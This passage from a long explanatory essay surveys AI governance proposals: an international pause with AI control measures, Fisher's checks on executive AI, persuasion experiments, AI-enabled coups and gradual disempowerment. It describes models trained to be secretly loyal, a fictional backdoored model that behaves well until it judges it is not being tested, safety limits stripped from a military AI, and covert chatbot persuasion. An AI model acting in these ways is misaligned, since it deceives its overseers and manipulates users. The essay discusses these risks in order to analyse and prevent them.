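Christiano, by contrast, wants companies to protect their algorithms better, because a thief could use them to race ahead. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because Plan A makes algorithms public only after inspectors control nearly all the chips that could run them at scale. A government that published the algorithms before then would create the danger Christiano describes. Publication is also the hardest part of the plan to undo, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

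### Aligning AI with the help of AI

In the mid-2030s, the two governments halt progress at Top-Expert-Dominating AI and then use these AIs to work out how to align more powerful ones. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this in a decade without help. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

The plan relies on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it wants to, because the first expert-level AIs may not be trustworthy. The AIs run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Companies keep the AIs' reasoning readable. Researchers also create misaligned AIs on purpose, under strict conditions,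 to see what they try.

The AIs' first task is to help make their successors honest enough to do alignment research without faking it. Much larger numbers of AIs then look for designs that people can understand better or prove things about mathematically. People also have to decide which values the AIs should have, and when an AI should refuse a government's orders.

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks this stage would probably fail. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting people and AIs to converge on wrong answers. The honest conclusion might be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but people would be unlikely to listen. An AI that can't tell good alignment research from bad is a problem even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and guarding data centres doesn't help it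 judge research better. Kokotajlo accepts that some failures would stay hidden until it was too late to fix them.

Around 2040, once people are very confident the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers. For instance, an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Human leaders would still make everyday policy. The AIs build superintelligence only after this handover, and they can wait much longer if the problem remains unsolved.

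### Why 2040

Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in this scenario. Alexander gives several reasons for a delay of about ten years rather than fifty. Treaties break down, as New START did when Russia suspended it in 2023. A covert project gets closer to success every year. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a model that needs a giant data centre today may eventually need only a university's computers. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned AI might help prevent.

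*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes halting dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current AI that is safe. The halt would let the world work out what to do without having millions of expert-level AIs in the meantime.

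The AI Futures Project says the choice depends on how long a deal would last and whether more capable AIs would help with safety. It has some sympathy for Plan S, and the version it prefers also pauses for several years and then resumes. The historical record is weak evidence for its view that a complete halt would be less stable. The START treaties lasted about three decades, longer than Plan A would, while the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years.

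### Life during the slowdown

The delay would be the fastest economic change in history. The scenario's main figures, as 80,000 Hours and Alexander report them, are these:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 2032–33 | Annual economic growth reaches about 85% |
| 2033 | A "Citizen's Dividend" starts at $25,000 per person per year |
| Mid-2030s | AI progress pauses at top-expert level |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
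| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work |
| 2040 | People hand some powers to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows |

The economy nearly doubles in size every year, though some summaries describe this as growth doubling. At 85% a year, an economy doubles in a little over 13 months. The countries in the deal agree to let the economy double at most once a year, and they enforce this cap by limiting computing power and letting companies trade permits. A footnote in the scenario puts world output at roughly 200 times its starting level by the end of the 2030s, which is an average growth rate of 70% a year and under the cap.

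The dividend is harder to reconcile with the economy's growth, because it grows 64-fold in two years while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold. This is partly because governments tie the dividend to the production of computing power, which rises much faster than total output. The figures also allow for extreme falls in prices, and they don't mean that an American lives 64 times as well in 2035 as in 2033.

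In the scenario, 62% of Americans have jobs in 2027. By 2037, AIs and robots produce goods so cheaply that people without work live in new apartments and feel very rich. Kokotajlo finds the social effects much harder to predict, but expects today's political factions to break up and new ones to form around different questions.

Several rules keep power spread out. Competing companies offer similar AIs, and because their training is public, a company can't secretly make its AI favour one party in an election. The fastest industrial growth happens in special zones that all the countries monitor. The growth cap also has a military purpose. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and an equally large Chinese economy by 100%, the American one would be nine times as big after ten years.

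This pace is slow compared with the default forecast, because the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence takes about five years instead of two months. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. He argues that even if AI stopped improving today, businesses would need 20 years to exploit it fully, and the effect would be as large as that of the internet.

These figures are among the weakest parts of the plan. They require robots to build factories and more robots at a rate no industry has come close to. Mowshowitz finds them too optimistic but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. That seems right for the inspections and the alignment work. But the dividend would be far smaller in a slower economy, though fewer people would have lost their jobs.

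### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Limits on large data centres work only as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that software progress triples training efficiency each year. If that continued for ten years, training that now takes 100,000 chips would take about two. At half that rate of progress, it would take about 400, which a government or a company could easily hide.

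Plan A tries to slow the discovery of new algorithms by getting most of its progress from larger training runs and by using open research to make new algorithms less profitable. But researchers make important discoveries even when they don't expect to keep them secret; Google, for example, published the transformer. A stronger argument for the plan is that a small secret laboratory could neither find nor use algorithmic gains that appear only in very large models. If most gains are of this kind, inspections could work for the ten years the plan needs, but they could fail much sooner if a small group could discover an entirely new approach on modest hardware.

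A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post argues that the AIs would break the limit, because millions of systems at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. The plan prevents this by controlling which experiments the AIs may run. But the same AIs would be researching how minds like theirs work, and some of what they learned about alignment would probably also help someone build a more capable system.

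### Cheating and collapse

The new data centres could make a broken deal more dangerous than no deal. Kokotajlo says a race that resumed after several years might start with 10 or even 100 times as many chips, a problem Davidson calls "dry tinder".

The proposed answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to stop the United States from taking them. China can threaten the American sites in the same way. Each side could also hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. The aim is to return both countries, without a war, to the computing power they had before the deal.

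Kyle Corbitt, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because it is an easy target. Each government would also have to believe that the other would destroy trillions of dollars' worth of equipment in a crisis, and a government that expected an attack might attack first. The switches avoid some of these problems, but only if neither side can secretly disable them.

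### Who would run the laboratories

In the scenario, private companies keep developing AI under public rules. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement finds this unlikely. If a president believed that superintelligence was near and could be used as a weapon, the government would probably take over the companies, and it might already have the legal means. Voters who disliked the AI companies might also prefer a takeover to a complicated treaty.

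The deal could survive nationalisation, because inspectors could monitor a state's data centres as they would a company's. Nationalisation might even simplify negotiations. But it would undermine the aim of spreading power, since one government would own all the leading American AI. Published research would then matter even more, because citizens would have few other ways to find out what the government was training its AI to do.

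Naam objects to the controls themselves. He accepts that the proposals are meant to prevent authoritarianism, but thinks they violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. The rules apply mainly to giant data centres and leave customers' conversations private, so comparisons with totalitarian states are exaggerated. Still, governments would decide who may own advanced chips and what research a company may do with them, and later leaders could abuse those powers. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a serious risk of losing control.

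The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, ties this disagreement to a more basic one about how AI will develop. If AI is a normal technology, he would side with the critics. If superintelligence is coming by 2030, he finds Plan A naive but every other option "naive squared". He doesn't know which is true.

### The cost of waiting

A delay could also lead to deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented. Alexander replies that Plan A would still lead to a cure for cancer by about 2035, long before most people expect one. He contrasts this with a race that ends with machines consuming the solar system in 2033.

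Suppose, however, that a race would have brought the cures in 2033. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so up to 20 million more people would die in the two extra years, or about 0.25% of the world's population. The delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.25 percentage points. In a more extreme case, superintelligence would end all deaths in 2030, and around 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay. The delay would then have to reduce the risk by more than 7 percentage points.

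Kokotajlo believes that AIs will more likely than not turn on people if the race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. On those numbers, the delay is easily worth it. For someone who puts the risk from racing at 1%, only the first delay could be justified. The calculation assumes the delay works and leaves out future generations, whose interests would strengthen the case for caution.

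### Too little time for a deal

The story's president acts in 2029, but the November 2026 forecasts put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Alexander estimates that even if governments began preparing the monitoring equipment now, it would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. If the forecasters are right, the treaty would probably come too late.

Governments could reach a cruder agreement sooner. They could ban new training runs before agreeing on anything else, and at first check compliance through sales records, satellite images and on-site inspectors. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, argues that it would be useful even if governments carried it out partially or badly, because inspections and openness provide much of the benefit. A gap in the inspections would also matter less in a one-year pause than in a ten-year one.

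Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese companies build on American advances. In the July interview, 80,000 Hours reported that the authors gave Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Proposals in Washington

In July, Axios described the political obstacles as a deadlocked Congress, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. By autumn, some members of Congress wanted to go further than Plan A. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor"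 traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a ban, according to Newsweek.

The bill resembles Plan S more than Plan A, which allows companies to build expert-level AI under inspection. As an American law, it also could not bind China. Supporters could treat it as the domestic first step that Kokotajlo recommends, but without a route to an agreement, it would face the usual objection that China would take the lead.

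Casar has also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. This is close to Plan A's ban on intelligence explosions, and would leave companies free to sell AI for most other purposes. Such a ban would be hard to define. A law covering any AI that helps build better AI would prohibit the way every leading laboratory now writes code, but if it covered only AI that designs its successor without human help, a company could comply by having someone approve each step.

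A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo's group suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research and development. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that had to cut its research share from 60% to 20% would still improve its software at 61% of the previous speed if its research labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be larger if AIs did much of that labour, because they would also have to run on the remaining chips. Such a limit could therefore delay an intelligence explosion but might not prevent one.

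Other proposals would prepare for a deal without committing anyone to it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing abroad that would not need China's consent. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead and give the government more time and leverage.

Buterin suggests a compromise between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't. They would agree now on certain events, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, and become much more open to a pause if enough of them happened. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction. An intelligence explosion could also be over before unemployment reached 25%, because AI companies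 are automating their own research before most other jobs. A trigger based on how fast AI is improving inside the companies would give an earlier warning, but only if outsiders were allowed to measure it.

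## A good outcome through stronger democratic institutions

The coalition of democracies and the deal with China both depend on governments not turning powerful AI against their own citizens. The programmer Jordan Fisher doubts that today's institutions can prevent such abuse. In *Liberty by Design*, he argues that democracies need to rebuild their checks on power before AI takes over the work of government. The longer version assumes that developers have already made AI safe and aligned to its users. Fisher thinks this success would bring its own danger, because an AI that faithfully serves its user would also serve a would-be dictator.

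### Staff who can refuse

Fisher thinks a free society relies heavily on the people who carry out orders, as well as on more familiar checks on power like constitutions, courts and elections. A president who wants to jail a rival needs agents to invent evidence and prosecutors to bring the case, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist. Leaders know this, so they often don't give such orders. One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles in 1983 as a false alarm. An AI that always did as it was told might have passed the warning on.

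Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, and each of them independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 87%. If AI replaces 95 of them, the chance falls to about 10%, even though the law hasn't changed and the remaining five people are no more corrupt.

Governments' shortage of staff also protects people. Governments have been able to record phone calls for decades, but they have never had enough people to listen to them all. There are so many laws that almost everyone breaks one at some point, usually without consequences. An automated police force could notice every offence, and a leader who controlled it could choose which ones to punish. Elections might also come too rarely. If AI made society change ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would bring as much change as 40 years do now.

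This hidden check has often failed. Fisher acknowledges that soldiers commit atrocities and that Stalin and Hitler captured the elites around them. Nobody can count the abuses it has prevented, because an order that a leader never gave leaves no record. But the check can be useful without being reliable, since a leader who faces even a one-in-three chance of exposure may decide not to try.

### AI for legislatures and courts

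Fisher expects AI to strengthen the executive branch first, because that branch already has by far the largest workforce. Congress has no comparable workforce to oversee it. In 1978, Congress put inspectors general inside federal agencies to report illegal activity, but it left the executive branch to manage them. AI inspectors would not need managers, and Congress could run as many as it needed to keep up with the executive branch.

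He proposes that Congress should have AI as capable as the president's, with as much computing power to run it. Congress's AI would see every instruction to the executive's AI, every answer and the reasoning behind it. If it found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing power. That threat may be hard to carry out. If the same AI ran air defence and pension payments, a shutdown would harm the public, and a president could dare Congress to order one. A threat to cut off a single agency would be more credible.

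Government AI would also have to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers and officials must. This could be a stronger check than human conscience, because every copy of the AI would refuse, whereas perhaps only the bravest people would. But someone has to decide how confident an AI should be that an order is unconstitutional before it disobeys the president, a question MacAskill and Moorhouse raise. Refusing at the slightest doubt would paralyse the government, but an AI that refused only when it was certain would be easy to fool with a plausible excuse.

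The refusals also have to survive pressure from the customer. Fisher tells a second, darker story in which a general complains that the military's AI keeps rejecting orders. The company that makes the AI needs the contract, so a few employees remove the AI's ethical limits. Nobody else there notices, because management has already restricted each researcher to a narrow part of the work.

To catch such changes, Fisher wants AI systems to audit how companies train their models, then forget everything they saw if they find nothing wrong. Such an auditor could look at everything without leaking it, which might ease the worry about competitors that led Anthropic to redact METR's study. However, the public would get a verdict without the evidence, so people would need very good reasons to trust the auditor.

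Fisher's solution is a "trust relay", in which people check the first powerful AIs while humans still build them, and those AIs then check their successors. AIs from several companies also check one another. If each of three companies' AIs had a 10% chance of hiding a serious flaw, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be only 0.1%. But companies use similar data and methods, so their AIs may well share flaws.

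The relay has to start before AI takes over building AI. In August 2026, Claude did none of Anthropic's AI research fully autonomously, so there was still time to start, but probably not much.

### A president against the new checks

Fisher uses a short story set in 2030 to show how his proposals would work together. Superintelligence arrived in late 2027, and the government quickly automated itself. Congress passed several laws to keep control of the new systems. The president, whom nearly everyone hates, now wants to destroy Susan McSusan, who ran against him in 2028.

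On his first day, he tells the FBI's AI to investigate his political opponents and do whatever it takes to build a case. The AI replies that using the FBI for political aims is illegal. A 2027 law stops him by requiring all government AI to follow the Constitution.

He then claims, as a pretext, that McSusan is a terrorist working with a foreign enemy, and the AI agrees to investigate. Meanwhile, a North Korean superintelligence starts fabricating evidence for him. But every request he makes also goes to a sealed AI that Congress controls. To protect national secrets, this AI alerts human senators only when it finds something suspicious. It tells them the request is legal but unusual, and they approve about $10,000 of computing power for a closer look.

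North Korea uses American companies it secretly controls to plant records of bribes in the companies' own accounts, and its AI hacks McSusan's email to add matching messages. The FBI's AI believes the false evidence and recommends prosecution. The court system has its own AI, so a first hearing starts within five minutes. McSusan automatically gets an AI defender, and a human judge will decide whether the case deserves a full trial. The defender examines the companies' records of everything their AIs read and did, and finds that the AIs' actions don't follow from what they read, so someone outside must have interfered. Congress's AI has been following the hearing and asks for a bigger budget to find out who. The North Korean AI notices the search and tells the president to back off.

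The president decides he needs an AI that will obey him. By law, Congress has to audit any AI the government uses, so the North Korean AI builds an open-source model that behaves well until it concludes that nobody is testing it. A thorough audit would probably expose this, so North Korea launches a huge cyberattack that forces Congress to divert computing power to defence, and the president publicly demands quick approval of his new model. This time, citizens stop him. Every American has a guaranteed allowance of computing power, and a million people pool theirs to examine the model. They find the hidden behaviour and publish the evidence, which anyone can confirm by asking their own AI.

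In this story, every check fails at some point, and another makes up for it. The FBI's AI fails to detect a lie that the defender exposes, and citizens do the audit when Congress runs short of computing power. Real institutions would need the same overlap. But every step also needs people willing to act. If the president's allies had controlled the group of senators, they could have ignored the warning, however good the AI behind it was. The timetable is also demanding, since Congress passes the laws on oversight and audits in 2026.

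Citizens could play their part only if they had AI that the government didn't control. Fisher wants this AI to be open-source, including its training data, and able to reason well but too weak to help build weapons. Nobody knows whether such an AI could find a flaw that a superintelligence had tried to hide, even with the computing power of a million people.

### Why elections and markets may keep correcting errors

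Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, have more confidence in existing markets and elections. They compare today's predictions of disaster with those of Karl Marx, who saw wages being pushed down and wealth becoming more concentrated in the early industrial economy and expected a crisis. Democracies built welfare states instead, and wages are now far higher than in his time. Nobody could have predicted the details. They conclude that foreseeing the right future matters less than having institutions that keep finding better ones.

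Elections can correct mistakes even if voters know little about policy. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct mistakes will matter more as the future gets harder to predict and as longer lives let dictators keep bad policies in place longer.

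Elections also affect how leaders spend money. A dictator who depends on 1,000 supporters and has $1 billion to reward them can give each one $1 million. A president who needs 50 million votes could give each voter only $20 from the same $1 billion, so it makes more sense to pay for something everyone can use, such as medical research. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would change in the far future, as long as leaders still have to win elections.

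They defend markets by arguing that prices gather information from millions of people, much of which those people couldn't put into words. A nurse may not know what salary would persuade her to move to another city until a hospital offers it. A superintelligent planner could process far more data than any ministry, but it would still lack information that appears only when people make choices. Early owners of a scarce resource don't necessarily stay powerful, because high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. If that fails, governments can break up a monopoly, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

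But these corrections were slow. Standard Oil was about 40 years old when the government broke it up in 1911, and most of the workers Marx wrote about died before the welfare state existed. Goldstein and Salib are mainly concerned with the far future, and their argument is weaker for the takeoff, when one company could gain a lead of many years between two elections. Their argument also depends on leaders leaving office after they lose, which Fisher wants his checks to guarantee.

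Goldstein and Salib agree that institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically". Their example is AIs that have their own goals and might deserve a vote. If every AI could vote, anybody with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and decide an election. A country could cap the AIs' total share of the vote or limit how fast they reproduce. It could also deny the vote to AIs that merely serve a particular person, since that person already has one. Many of these rules would probably have to be in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't remove them.

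### Building the tools early

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments can't leave all institutional reform to superintelligence, because some reforms are possible only beforehand, while nobody knows who will end up with the power. Almost everyone in the United States might now support a rule that stops one person from taking complete control of the government, but someone about to gain that control would have every reason to block it. The United States and China might also agree in advance to share the benefits of AI, because most people value a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources more than a one-in-five chance of all of them. Once one country had won, it would no longer have that incentive to share.

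They also want developers to start building AI that checks facts, makes forecasts and advises on policy. Such tools take time to earn trust. If an AI had published thousands of forecasts, officials could check whether the events it rated 70% likely had happened about 70% of the time. They would then know how much to rely on it in a crisis. Without such a record, they might be afraid to follow the AI's advice, even if it was just as good.

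Some of the obstacles are mundane. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best AI models, although the public could. Governments can fix this with secure systems, confidentiality agreements and training, but these take time to arrange, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if AI were improving very quickly.

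Better advice helps only if leaders listen to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty and ideology, and could choose AI the same way. A flattering AI would give a minister better arguments for whatever the minister already believed. Early standards for how AI advisers behave could make this less likely, especially if companies adopted them before governments became their biggest customers.

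### Experiments on finding agreement

The best-known test of AI in public debate is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members ranked and criticised them, and the AI wrote a revised version.

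The experiments involved 5,734 people. In a direct comparison, participants chose the AI's statement over a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. Results were similar in a group chosen to represent the British population. The AI had a modest advantage over the human mediators, and it didn't check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. But an AI mediator can work with thousands of groups at once, which no team of people could do.

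Fisher hopes to see much wider use of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens debate a policy and make recommendations. They are hard to run now because the organisers need many experts and the members have jobs. Fisher expects AI to do the organising, and unemployment to leave people with plenty of time. The Habermas Machine study suggests that AI could also help members reach agreement, although it didn't test whether their recommendations would make good policy.

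AI can also correct false beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Later work suggested that the AI succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts.

People may even listen to AI more willingly than to each other. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to the opposing position when they thought a political message came from AI than when they thought it came from a person. They were also more willing to share and look for counterarguments, and less hostile to the other side. This may be because people think AI has no stake in the argument. If so, the benefit could disappear once political campaigns use AI routinely.

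### Experiments on persuasion

An AI that can persuade people to give up a conspiracy theory may be just as good at persuading them to support a bad policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. A control group discussed something unrelated to politics.

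AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had three weeks to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
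| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. How often they felt the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

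The senators in Fisher's story depend on an AI to explain what the president's AI is doing. If their AI gave them a flood of detail, they might agree with it for the wrong reasons, which is a problem for his plan. They could ask several independent AIs to check the claims. Regulators could also require political chatbots to write short, slow messages. This would remove the chatbots' advantage over trained debaters in a single conversation, but one AI could still talk to millions of people at once.

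In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for years. The result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers, though giving away a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

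Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. The researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Conditions in the original conversations were also unusually favourable, since participants had volunteered for a study and typically spent 14 minutes discussing a policy, much longer than most voters would.

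AI may nevertheless be more effective than the methods campaigns use now. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

All of these experiments tested open persuasion. An AI company could also influence its users secretly while helping them with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their views on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever it could raise the subject without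 arousing suspicion. The others kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert campaign would move someone in the middle past about 1% of other people, and the open conversation would move them past about 14%.

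The result is reassuring, especially since the researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be fairly easy to change. But the covert chatbot could argue only when a suitable subject came up, and a company could try for years on many issues. Small effects can also decide elections. If voters were evenly split, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations towards one side would produce a result of about 51.4% to 48.6%. That would require nearly every voter to use the same biased chatbot, and its influence on a policy question to carry over fully to votes. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wants a meaningful effect has to persuade people openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

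## Whether democracy survives when AI does the work

Better tools for legislatures and fairer public debate help only if citizens can still overrule the people who run the most powerful AI. There are two arguments that citizens could lose that power even if every AI did exactly what its developers intended. The first is that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat everybody else, so democracy would last only as long as the controller allowed it. The second is that governments respect citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service, so rights would erode without a coup once AI supplied all three.

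### The loss of balance

The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* makes the argument about control ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It has four steps:

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single person or group can do too much damage.
2. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opponent, including a national army.
3. Alignment doesn't restore the balance, because an AI that serves its controller will also help the controller keep power.
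4. Once a superintelligence exists, democracy therefore continues only if its controller lets it.

The essay imagines that DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the project's head decides to seize power. The AI defeats any soldiers the president sends to the data centres, and the agency can ignore an order from Congress to hand the AI over. Starting the project in a democracy does not prevent this, which is a problem for Amodei's plan to have democracies build powerful AI first.

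One reader replied that DARPA's staff would probably hand over the AI voluntarily, or that the government would take control of the project earlier. That may be right, but then the president would control the superintelligence, and everyone else would depend on the president's restraint. The same reader worried that the more than 95% of people who aren't American would have no say.

The reader also compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons, pointing out that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, didn't take over the United States. But a bomb can't arrest judges or collect taxes, so anyone who tried to rule with nuclear weapons would still need thousands of people to do those jobs, and those people could refuse.

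The least certain step in the essay's argument is the claim that a superintelligence could defeat an army, which comes from arguments that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity. Just after a software intelligence explosion, the controller would have extremely capable AI but few robots, and would have to win by hacking, persuading people or hiring them. If that took months, other people might still shut down the data centres.

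A small group might not need anything so powerful. In Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways to seize power with AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey one person, which would remove the human check that Fisher describes. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and those models could pass the loyalty on to successors they helped build. An army might then buy the AI without knowing about this loyalty. A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup.

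### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can't run unless people do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter even more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

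Their next premise is that AI will weaken both kinds of influence. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and governments will feel similar pressure from rival countries. As people earn less, they will have less to spend, so businesses will have less reason to make what people want. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.

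Trouble in one institution also spreads to others. For example, AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and become richer still. In the end, people can no longer influence what happens to them. They may even struggle to afford land and energy, because AI systems can use both more profitably.

Governments once had practical reasons to build schools and extend the vote, because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI ran the police and the army, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens, and it could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them.

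Rising incomes could hide workers' loss of leverage. American workers have received about 60% of the country's income for more than a century. If the economy grew tenfold while their share fell to 12%, their total income would double, but a general strike would threaten a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could happen without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying anyone.

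The weakest part of the argument is the claim that governments respect rights because they need people. Pensioners are a counterexample, since democracies generally look after them although few work or could fight. Their votes seem to be enough to protect them, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials run the elections and pay the pensions. No country has yet tested whether votes alone would protect people if almost nobody worked.

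Other critics doubt that AI will replace people so completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while AI still needed human help, governments would continue to need people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that human-level AI will lead to a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

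Estimates of the danger also differ. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging outcome) that human-level AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues consider the risk of disempowerment substantial and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

### Several developers instead of one

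If several companies or countries had equally strong AI, none of them could easily defeat all the others. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* accepts this as a possible way out if control of AI is widely spread at every stage and each new generation is too weak to overpower all the copies of the one before.

A rough calculation shows why this depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose a company has 10% of the world's AI chips and a six-month lead, and the owners of the other 90% join forces against it. Each side's strength is its number of chips times what its AI can do per chip.

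| Time for AI's strength per chip to double | Company's advantage per chip | Company's strength compared with everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 0.16 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 0.44 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 7.1 times |

A six-month lead is harmless in a slow takeoff, but it makes the leading company stronger than everyone else combined if the doubling time falls below about 1.9 months. This assumes that weaker AIs can make up for lower quality with greater numbers and that defence is as easy as attack. If attackers have an advantage, a much shorter lead could be enough.

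Spreading AI widely also poses problems. The best models need supercomputers, developers have strong incentives to keep those models to themselves, and wider access makes misuse easier. One reader of the essay was more hopeful because there might be many superintelligences that could police one another.

However, competition does not stop gradual disempowerment and would probably speed it up, because it gives companies and armies a reason to replace people with AI. That pressure exists whether takeoff lasts two years or twenty, but a slower takeoff helps because it gives voters several elections in which to respond while the economy still needs them.

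### AI that refuses to overthrow democracy

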